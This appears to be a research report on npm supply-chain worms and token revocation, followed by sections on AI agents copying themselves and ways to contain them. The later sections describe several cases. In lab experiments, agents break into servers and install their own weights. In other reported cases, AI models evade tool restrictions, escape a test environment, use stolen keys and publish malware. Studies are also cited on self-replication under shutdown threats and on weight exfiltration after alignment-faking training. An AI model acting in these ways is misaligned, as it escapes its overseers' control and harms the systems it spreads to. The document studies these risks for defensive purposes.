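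According to Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident*, npm estimated that the thief could have obtained tokens from about 4,500 accounts. npm deleted tens of thousands of tokens and found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen ones before then. The work temporarily overloaded npm's website.

The revocation came eight hours after the malicious release, which was soon enough against a thief who had to use each token by hand. A worm that doubled every hour, as ChainDrop did on average, would have grown 256-fold in that time unless it ran out of targets.

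### How npm restricted its tokens

After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub planned to allow only three ways of publishing on npm: a person using two-factor authentication, a pipeline using trusted publishing, or a program using a "granular" token that lasted seven days. Granular tokens were to replace the older classic tokens.

Two-factor authentication is awkward for a pipeline because nobody is there to confirm the login. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) therefore announced an option, off by default, that lets a granular token skip the second factor. Nine months later, ChainDrop needed tokens with this option turned on.

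| Date | Change | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New write tokens last 7 days by default and 90 at most | Publish until the token expires |
| 5 November 2025 | No new classic tokens; write tokens require two-factor authentication unless the maintainer chooses the bypass | Use old classic tokens or new bypass tokens |
| 9 December 2025 | GitHub revokes all classic tokens | Use bypass tokens |
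| 19 May 2026 | npm invalidates all bypass tokens that can publish | Use replacement tokens of the same kind |
| Announced 8 July 2026 | Bypass tokens can no longer manage accounts, packages or other tokens | Publish directly |
| January 2027 (planned) | Bypass tokens can no longer publish directly | Submit a version for a person to approve |

GitHub had first set 19 November as the last day for classic tokens, but they still worked when Shai-Hulud 2.0 struck on 24 November. GitHub revoked them 15 days later. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) also announced that ordinary logins had been shortened to two hours and that maintainers could use a new command to list and revoke their granular tokens. Likhith attributes the axios compromise of March 2026 to a stolen classic token, but no classic token worked by then, so the attackers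 probably used a granular one.

In February, a guest article in The Hacker News (2026) recommended that npm stop allowing tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. npm invalidated the existing ones on 19 May, the day of the AntV outbreak. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that npm announced the reset on GitHub's community forum and said it was meant to prevent similar attacks. By then the AntV worm had probably finished its burst of publishing, so the reset mattered mostly for whoever would have been infected next.

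Three outbreaks began in the three weeks ending that day. In the next 11 weeks, the only new one listed above was Miasma, which entered through a GitHub account. The reset may have helped by making usable tokens scarce for a time, but with so few outbreaks, the lull could also be chance.

GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* explains that, before the July restriction, a thief with a bypass token could use it to create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package. Revoking the original token after that would have achieved little. Likhith found text in ChainDrop's code suggesting that the worm could create such tokens. GitHub now requires a person to confirm these changes with two-factor authentication.

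### What the restrictions cost publishers

The May reset broke pipelines whose maintainers had done nothing wrong. Oleg explains in *npm's Granular Token Invalidation* that their releases failed until someone created a new token, stored it in the pipeline and reran the job. The November 2025 login changes caused trouble for people with older versions of Yarn, another install program, so GitHub temporarily restored the old login route for them.

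Short token lifetimes also create regular work. GitHub's original plan would have required maintainers to replace each token 52 times a year. Socket reports that after maintainers commented on the plan, GitHub made seven days the default lifetime and 90 days the maximum. A 90-day token has to be replaced about four times a year. Socket moved several of its own projects to trusted publishing instead and concluded that the benefits outweighed the work.

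npm did not support trusted publishing from the pipeline service CircleCI until April 2026, so some of the long-lived tokens that worms stole may have belonged to maintainers who had no practical alternative.

### Why ChainDrop still spread in August

npm let maintainers replace the tokens it had invalidated in May with new ones of the same kind. A bypass token created on the day of the reset, with the longest permitted lifetime, would have worked until 17 August. ChainDrop appeared on 4 August.

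A compulsory seven-day limit would probably not have stopped the worm either. Maintainers would have renewed their tokens every week, so their pipelines would still have held valid ones on the morning of the outbreak. ChainDrop used tokens within minutes of finding them. Shorter lifetimes mainly limit what a thief can do with a stolen token later.

The change planned for January 2027 is stronger because it removes the ability that ChainDrop relied on. If Datadog Security Labs is right about the conditions in the worm's code, the change would have prevented nearly all of the worm's automatic spread on npm. Likhith believes the worm could also get publishing credentials from hijacked pipelines, in which case some of the spread would have continued.

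Neither the reset nor the planned rule would have stopped the attackers from releasing ChainDrop's first 11 packages, because they used trusted publishing from a hijacked GitHub account.

### From the token to the account that controls it

The Hacker News article of February 2026 also predicted that trusted publishing would "almost completely erase" supply chain attacks if everyone used it. But an attacker who can control what the pipeline does doesn't need a stored token to publish. By the end of August, attackers had used trusted publishing to spread malware in the SAP, TanStack, Miasma and ChainDrop outbreaks, and to release the ten infected versions of a code-generation package.

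A trusted-publishing credential expires within minutes, so there is usually nothing left to revoke by the time anyone notices a bad release. But the attacker can run the pipeline again to get a new credential. To stop this, someone has to lock the attacker out of the GitHub account or configure npm to stop trusting the pipeline.

Cutting off the attackers' access appears to have taken a while in the ChainDrop outbreak. Datadog's timeline includes further changes to keyv's source code by an automated account between 11:30 and 11:47 UTC, up to 90 minutes after the first public alarm. The attackers had used the same account to plant their start-up hooks that morning, so they probably still had access.

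Control of the source code also let the attackers change the rules for releasing it. keyv's maintainer had used a setting outside the repository to choose which series of versions would get npm's "latest" label. The attackers edited the release script so that a value inside the repository overrode that setting, and their version 6.0.0 then got the label.

The Miasma attackers got around a different safeguard, the branch protection that projects often use to prevent unreviewed changes to their main branch. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attackers used a compromised maintainer account to create temporary branches with a counterfeit release pipeline. Because they never touched the main branch, its protection had no effect, and npm accepted what the pipeline published.

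keyv's provenance attestation names the exact change from which the pipeline built version 6.0.0, and that change was the attackers' own. As Likhith puts it, provenance shows which source code someone built but cannot show that anyone authorised it. An investigator can still use the record to find the malicious change quickly.

Likhith thinks any of three precautions on GitHub would have stopped the attack on keyv: phishing-resistant login, short-lived GitHub tokens with narrow permissions, or mandatory review of every change, even the owner's. Mandatory review may not have been enough, because someone with full control of a repository can usually turn it off. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland proposes that a second maintainer approve every release of the most popular 0.1% of packages, so that an attacker would have to compromise two people. This rule would be hard to apply to packages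 with only one maintainer.

### Taking over a package through an abandoned name

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security described a way to publish other people's packages without stealing credentials. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm had identified each trusted repository by its name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, but npm did not check it.

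If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could register that name, add a pipeline file with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish. The new release would carry a valid attestation with the maintainer's old repository name. Bloom tested the method on a package of its own.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. That is far fewer than keyv gets, but a worm can start in an obscure package, as the first Shai-Hulud did. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from the trusted repository, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first release.

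Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. npm also refuses trusted publishing from pipelines that start when someone posts a comment, because an outsider may be able to trigger them. Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Revoking tokens would not have helped here, because the maintainer had not lost any. The weak point was an old permission that nobody had withdrawn. The expiry rule withdraws such permissions automatically.

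### How long leaked secrets stayed valid

The worms of 2025 published much of what they stole, so researchers could test which secrets still worked. After the September outbreak, the secrets-detection company GitGuardian examined 278 leaked secrets. Half were temporary GitHub tokens that expired when their pipeline runs ended. Thirty-seven of the other 139 were still valid when GitGuardian published its findings, most of them GitHub tokens.

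The November outbreak leaked far more. In data from 24 November, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 were valid when it checked them a few days later. Some of the other 89% had expired or had never worked, and GitGuardian could not test every type, so we can't assume that victims had revoked them all.

npm tokens were among the slower ones to go. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked around 1 December, a week after the outbreak. By 28 December, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, that share was below 10%. GitHub revoked all classic tokens between those two dates, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

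| Type of credential | Revoked by 28 December 2025 | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud credentials | About 50% | Hundreds |
| Keys for AI services | Few | Over 200 |
| Keys for other online tools | Few | Dozens |

GitHub runs both services at the top of the table, so it can cancel their tokens without waiting for the victims. Victims usually have to cancel the other types of credentials themselves. Even a dozen stolen npm tokens could be dangerous, because the whole AntV outbreak came through a single account.

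Many victims hesitate to revoke a key because a program that depends on it may stop working. GitGuardian says companies leave known leaks alone for the same reason. Of the valid secrets it detected in public code in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. Most of those leaks had nothing to do with worms, and GitGuardian sells tools for dealing with leaks, but the figure suggests that the slow responses in the table are normal.

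### A monitor that punishes revocation

Some versions of the worm run code chosen by the attackers when a victim revokes a stolen GitHub token. Likhith found that ChainDrop can install a small monitoring program that checks every minute for 24 hours whether the token still works, and runs the code if GitHub rejects the token.

The damage depends on that code. In the May 2026 outbreak, it deleted the user's home folder, according to a Wiz analysis reported by VentureBeat. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes the same response in the October attack on Tensorlake. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malware in that attack as ChainDrop.

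In this case, revoking the stolen GitHub token first could destroy the victim's files and evidence of what the worm had done, although companies usually tell their staff to revoke a stolen credential before cleaning up. Responders have to disconnect the machine and remove the monitor before they revoke the token, and Likhith advises them to revoke it from a separate, clean machine.

This is difficult when the victim doesn't know about the infection. GitHub could revoke a leaked token it finds online, but it can't remove the monitor from the owner's laptop. Waiting 24 hours for the monitor to stop would give the thief another day with the token. If the token gives write access to a popular project, a day's delay is probably worse than one lost home folder. The choice is easier for build pipelines, where operators often delete the machine after each job. Wiz estimated that only 23% of the infections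 in November 2025 were on developers' machines.

The monitors described so far watch GitHub tokens, so npm could invalidate publish tokens in bulk, as it did in May, without triggering the monitors. A future version of the worm could watch publish tokens too.

ChainDrop also seems to have included a bluff. When the worm could not reach its server, it sometimes posted a victim's GitHub token publicly so that other infected machines could use it. The label on these posts warned that blocking the token would crash the live servers of all third-party clients.

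### What to revoke, how fast and in what order

The victims of the November 2025 outbreak would still have been exposed to other thefts if they had replaced only their publish tokens. AsyncAPI lost its key for Open VSX as well as its npm token. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, lost a GitHub token and its credentials for Google's Chrome extension store. On 25 December, Trust Wallet reported that attackers had stolen $7 million from users through a malicious update to its browser extension. The company later said it was highly confident that the theft was related to the worm.

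How long a victim has to revoke a stolen credential depends on what the attacker wants to do with it. A worm can publish with a stolen token in minutes, which is too fast for each victim to respond individually. A targeted theft takes longer because the attacker has to prepare it. The attackers registered the web address for the Trust Wallet theft on 8 December, two weeks after the outbreak, so Trust Wallet still had time to replace its credentials after the worm's spread had slowed.

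PostHog had deleted its infected packages and revoked the tokens behind them by 9:30 UTC on 24 November, about ten hours after the attackers' first release on Open VSX. New infections fell steeply that day, which Wiz credits to PostHog, AsyncAPI, npm and the software company Postman. They removed packages and revoked tokens at about the same time, so it is unclear from the drop how much each step contributed.

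Some machines kept leaking secrets for another month. Until 24 December, Wiz saw 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data a day. More than 90% of these infections came from the malicious AsyncAPI extension for code editors. Open VSX had removed the extension on 26 November, but editors kept the installed copy because there was no newer version to replace it. When AsyncAPI released a clean version with a higher version number, editors installed it automatically, and within five days the daily count of new repositories had fallen to a handful.

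A developer with that extension who replaced a stolen token in early December would have given the worm the new one too. Victims therefore have to clean the machine before they create new tokens on it. The registry can cancel their publish tokens as soon as it recognises the worm, without waiting for them, provided any new tokens it issues require a person's approval to publish.

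## How close are AI agents to copying themselves without help?

An AI agent that breaks into machines and installs its own model there doesn't need a publish token, so a registry couldn't stop it by revoking one. Agents have already spread this way in laboratory tests, and some of the copies attacked more machines. But researchers told the agents to spread and gave them poorly protected machines to attack.

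Such tests measure capability, which is whether an agent can copy itself when it tries. Propensity is whether it tries when nobody has asked it to. An agent released on purpose needs only the capability, while one acting on its own initiative needs both.

### From separate steps to a complete copy

Early tests covered the steps of self-replication one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. AISI tested seven leading models, and none could do every step. They did well at tasks such as using a cloud company's interface, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

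According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds 7% of the time would score above 50%. AISI cautions that an agent that succeeded on every separate task still might not be able to copy itself from start to finish. An agent that gets through each of eight steps 90% of the time would finish all eight only 43% of the time.

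Other researchers tested the whole copying process but gave the agent access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in. Air and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment of this kind had a 70% success rate with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves. Air and colleagues also report that AISI's measure of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

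### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. Each run used two isolated environments on a GPU server, one holding the agent and the other a website with a single deliberate weakness. The prompt told the agent to break in, find login details stored there and use them to install a working copy of a model. A copy that answered requests counted as a success even if it could not attack anything itself.

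The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers in its weights.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Refused | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
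| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Refusals greatly lower some of these rates. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of all its runs, but in 33% of those where it agreed to try. For open-weight models, the rate that excludes refusals better indicates what a determined attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals out.

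The equal percentages are weak evidence for Air and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. With 48 and 36 runs, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 also had to install a much larger model than Qwen3.6-27B did.

Progress is clearer within each family of commercial models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced 2 working copies in 36 runs. Opus 4.5 produced 6 in 37, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, produced 29 in 36. The two older Opus models gained full control of the target every time, so all of the Opus family's improvement was in installing and starting the copy. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 runs between them.

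The targets were also easy to attack because they had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. Anyone who got past the first weakness could reach the login details, which Air and colleagues say is rare on real websites. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, compared the experiment to automated cyber intrusion. The results show that these models can copy themselves once they have a way in, but provide much less evidence about how often a model could get into a defended server.

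### Copies of copies

To test whether the copies could spread further, Air and colleagues saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself. They started a new run from that machine against a target with a different weakness, and later repeated this with a third.

| Copying step | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Second | 10 of 114 | 9% |
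| Third | 6 of 94 | 6% |

A copied model has the same weights as the original, so the falling rate doesn't mean that copies get worse at attacking. In the third step, the agent gained full control of its target in 90 of 94 runs, but it started the helper agent that was supposed to do the copying in only 29 of them. The targets and the state of the starting machine also changed from step to step, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repeated copying.

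An agent's reproduction number is the number of attempts each copy makes before someone stops it, multiplied by the success rate. At a 6% success rate, a copy would have to make about 16 attempts to replace itself, while at 33% it would need three. These figures assume that every attempt has a suitable target, as it did in the tests.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent again after each copy. When the agent had to start its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

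Air and colleagues also had an agent copy itself along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights and software there, and started a new agent with the same prompt. That agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and its copy did the same to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes without any human action, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

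The researchers set up each machine so that the prompt's target name led to the next machine in the chain. The agents still had to find the weakness, a different one each time. One completed chain shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would succeed.

### The time, data and hardware for each copy

Air and colleagues report that one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the three-hop chain averaged 54 minutes per hop. That is close to ChainDrop's average doubling time of about an hour, but the agents spent no time looking for machines to attack.

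Most of the data an agent has to move is its weights. At 119 gigabytes, Qwen3.5-122B is roughly 170,000 times the size of ChainDrop's main file. Sending it within an hour requires a connection of over 260 megabits per second. Data centres have such connections, but at 100 megabits per second the transfer alone would take more than two and a half hours. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying them from their own machine. Nobody had suggested this to them, and Opus 4.6 did it most often.

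Renting the two H100 GPUs that run Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour in total. The two smaller Qwen3.6 models each ran on a single A100, at $1 to $2 an hour, and should also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. An attacker can therefore start cheaply, but few servers on the public internet have such hardware for the agent to take over.

The largest commercial models are much harder to move. Some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Qwen3.5-122B (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Models that large have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

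### A worm in a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built a worm and released it into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm started with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, so it had to find its own targets. The researchers ran the test 15 times, for seven days each. According to Matsuoka's summary of the results, the worm gained administrator rights on an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached seven generations, so the last copy was seven steps from the attacker's machine.

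The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator rights in only 44%. It usually failed because of mistakes in its attack code. It still reached most machines because other copies tried again. It also used published information to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended.

ChainDrop spread far faster than this worm, which grew from one machine to about 21 in the week it had. That much growth takes a little over four doublings, which ChainDrop managed in about four hours on average. This worm's growth was roughly linear at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether it would have kept growing at that pace on the internet.

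In these runs the worm copied its software but not its model. All the copies sent their requests to a shared group of GPUs, because the researchers didn't have enough hardware for every simulated network. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared GPUs may have made the main runs faster than a real outbreak starting from one GPU machine.

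Guan and colleagues also did more of the work in advance than Air and colleagues, who used general-purpose agent harnesses in the Palisade experiments. Guan and colleagues wrote a special harness after earlier versions kept making errors at the copying stage. It had ready-made tools for packing up the worm, installing what it needed and starting the copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The result shows what a skilled team can build around a modest open-weight model, which matters most for the threat from criminals and governments.

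Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Matsuoka therefore considers the study stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt to new targets than that it can operate unnoticed. The researchers had deliberately left out features that would hide the worm.

### Small models on cheap devices

The need for a data-centre GPU may become less of an obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether an AI worm could run on household devices instead. In one test, Anthropic split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it.

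The model produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that rate, an agent would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens of plans and commands. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on such devices to double every few days.

In a separate test of spreading, the researchers built a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working AI model onto all eight in four of five trials. In the fifth, it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

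According to the same report, GLM-5.2 was installing a model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself. The model it left behind was probably too weak to continue. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is only one part of self-replication. The researchers also divided Gemma among the TV boxes by hand, so neither test shows a model spreading itself across such boxes.

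Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nolan reports that when earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. An agent that spreads could therefore get better at installing itself without any change to its weights.

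Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that the open machines make their result an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as writing that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

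Kurtzer is right that the test doesn't show an AI worm spreading through real homes. But cheap devices with poor security are common. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than 2 million, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. At 15 boxes per copy, that would be enough for about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but the worm would have to find the devices, break into them and coordinate them, which the tests simplified or left out.

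### Do agents copy themselves without being asked?

Zhang and colleagues tested how inclined agents are to copy themselves by giving them ordinary jobs in which making copies could help. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and had permission to change how the cluster ran. In the first job, the service was overloaded and the agent had to get it running properly again. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Neither job's instructions mentioned copying. They tested 21 models, with ten trials per job, and counted how often a model made more copies than the job required.

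In the first job, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over ten trials and never made more than it needed, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and made too many in every trial. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 copies and went over the limit in nine of ten trials, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

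This conclusion goes too far. A human engineer would also start extra copies of a service that was overloaded or kept shutting down, and the agents had permission to do so. Making too many copies is wasteful, but it is weak evidence of a survival drive. The agents also did not break into anything. The commercial models ran on their developers' servers, so an extra copy of Claude's service contained no copy of Claude's weights.

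The evidence that threats make agents break rules is also weak. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the first job with a ban on using the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they also warned it that failure would lead to shutdown, it made copies in three. They describe this as a tendency to disregard rules when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. The number of trials with too many copies rose from none to two, which is only slightly stronger evidence.

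Some of the paper's claims also conflict with its own results. It says that the Claude models stopped all copying under the ban. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials. The paper also says that step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-32B less risky in the second job, where its risk score was 0.70 with reasoning and 0.85 without. Under the paper's formula, the version without reasoning could not have scored above 0.70, so the scores were probably swapped. If so, reasoning made the model riskier in that job.

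Researchers have seen models try to copy their weights in more artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. This shows that a model can develop a tendency to try to copy itself under particular conditions, though its normal rate may be very low.

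According to Air and colleagues, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models became much more capable of it. That is reassuring about the models and situations AISI tested up to 2025. Air and colleagues expect agents to become more likely to try to replicate themselves as companies train them for longer tasks, because an agent that has been shut down cannot finish its task. They did not test this prediction.

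AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from its list of reasons to apply stronger safeguards.

### Malware that calls a language model

Some real malware already uses a language model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a program that attackers emailed to government offices. LameHug sent written task descriptions to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned to gather information about the computer and collect documents.

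In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence team described PromptFlux, an experimental program that used the company's Gemini model to rewrite its own code to evade antivirus software. PromptFlux also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it closer to a worm than LameHug is. Google's team judged that the version it examined could not yet break into a victim's computer or network.

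Conventional code controlled LameHug and PromptFlux, and a model supplied commands or new code when asked. Neither program contained the model it used, so Hugging Face could refuse LameHug's requests, and Google could cancel the key that gave PromptFlux access to Gemini. The agents in the Palisade experiments, by contrast, had to find a weakness, break in and solve installation problems themselves, and the open-weight ones copied their model to the machine they broke into.

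## Which containment measures would work against an AI agent that still depends on others' services?

LameHug and PromptFlux would each lose access to its model if the single company that serves it refused its requests. Any agent that needs a hosted model, a rented machine, a cloud account or a means of payment that it cannot replace has the same weakness. The provider can withdraw the service, much as npm can stop accepting a stolen token.

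But npm is a single registry, while several companies sell access to capable models and many more rent out machines. An agent that loses access to one model may have a stolen key for another. An agent that runs its own weights doesn't need a model vendor, but if it rents its machine, the cloud company can still switch that machine off.

### Counterparts of the registry's measures

Most measures that npm and GitHub used against the worms have a counterpart at these companies. Several involve API keys, which are stored secrets that let a program use an online service in a customer's name, as a publish token does on npm.

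| On a registry | Counterpart for AI agents | Who can do it | What it would stop | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown of infected packages | Closing model-access and cloud accounts | Model vendors and cloud companies | Every copy that uses the account | Records that connect an agent's actions to an account |
| Mass token reset | Revoking API keys in bulk | The company that issued the keys | Copies that run on stolen keys | A quick way for legitimate customers to get new keys |
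| Staged publishing | A person's approval before an agent opens accounts or starts machines | Cloud companies, or the agent's operator | New copies that need a new machine or account | An approval step that the agent cannot complete itself |
| Waiting periods | A delay before new accounts can rent a lot of computing power | Cloud companies | Fast growth through newly opened accounts | Default limits, and staff who check new accounts during the delay |
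| Shared malware lists | Incident sharing between providers | Model vendors and cloud companies together | An agent that moves from one provider to another | Agreed contacts, and permission to share customer data |

### Closing accounts and withdrawing models

A vendor can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*. The US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If an agent had relied on either model, every copy of it would have lost access, wherever it was running.

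Every legitimate customer lost the models too. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026), so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products had used for a year would do far more damage, and a vendor would probably want stronger evidence first.

Closing one account does less harm, but the vendor has to know which account the agent is using. The vendor can easily cut off copies that share a key. If each copy uses a different key, stolen from the machine it broke into, the copies look like unrelated customers, and the vendor has to recognise them by the content of their requests. Vendors are better placed to do this than registries, because every request to a hosted model passes through the vendor's computers, while a registry receives only the finished package.

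Cutting off an agent's access to its model doesn't clean the infected machines. The agent harness stays on disk, and any conventional program the agent has already started keeps running. Copies of the agent can resume if they get another key to the model.

### Revoking keys in bulk

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used other people's developer keys, which they found online, to get data from the US Census Bureau, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*. The article also describes an OpenAI research model that made a researcher's GitHub token public while trying to cheat at proving a theorem. These agents weren't copying themselves, but a self-replicating agent could use stolen keys, such as those that Shai-Hulud 2.0 leaked, to run its copies at the victims' expense.

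An AI company could cancel every key of a vulnerable kind, as npm did with its bypass tokens in May. npm's reset delayed some releases, but an AI company's would interrupt products while people were using them. The company can make such a reset less necessary by putting a spending limit on each key and automatically cancelling any key that appears in public.

Each company can revoke only the credentials it issued. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. TechSpot reports that the attack involved compromised accounts on four services, so stopping it by revocation alone could have required all four to act.

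### Approvals, limits and waiting periods

A cloud company could apply the idea behind staged publishing by letting an agent request new machines but requiring a person to confirm each request with a credential the agent can't reach. If the confirmation code arrives in an inbox the agent can read, the agent can approve its own request.

The cloud company also has to enforce this rule itself, because limits on an agent's tools are easy to get around. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude used link-shortening services to avoid restrictions in its tool for fetching web pages. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) found that a coding agent could still produce five of ten effects from a command line after losing every tool named for a particular purpose. Taking away an agent's tool for starting machines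 would achieve little if the agent could send the same request to the cloud company another way.

Takashita also calculates how strict approvals have to be when agents start other agents. Suppose each agent asks to start five more. If reviewers approve fewer than one request in five, each agent starts fewer than one successor on average, and the number of agents falls. If they approve two in five, the number doubles with each generation on average. In that case, Takashita concludes, only a fixed limit on the total number of starts will contain the spread.

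On a cloud account, that limit could be a maximum number of machines or a maximum bill. It works even if nobody recognises the agent. It is also more practical than having a person approve every machine, since many large customers run software that starts and stops machines all day as traffic changes. These customers would need approval only to raise the limit. An agent with access to many accounts could still use up the allowance on each.

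A waiting period would prevent someone from opening an account and renting a hundred GPUs the same afternoon. If every copy needed a new account with a three-day wait, each generation would take at least that long. The reproduction number R would stay the same, though, unless someone found and closed some of the accounts during the wait. Three days might be long enough for the owner of a stolen payment card to report the theft, for example.

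An agent could avoid the delay by opening accounts in advance or stealing the login for an old one. If it used a hosted model, it might need too little computing power of its own to reach the limit.

Sign-up requirements can also hinder an agent. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Android Authority reports that it tried to get money to pay for a phone number, presumably to pass a sign-up check. If so, the agent still got the package onto PyPI despite the check. The package was available for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials.

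### Checking who rents the machines

Cloud companies could check customers' identities before renting them powerful machines. A new US rule already requires some information about customers, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips in other countries.

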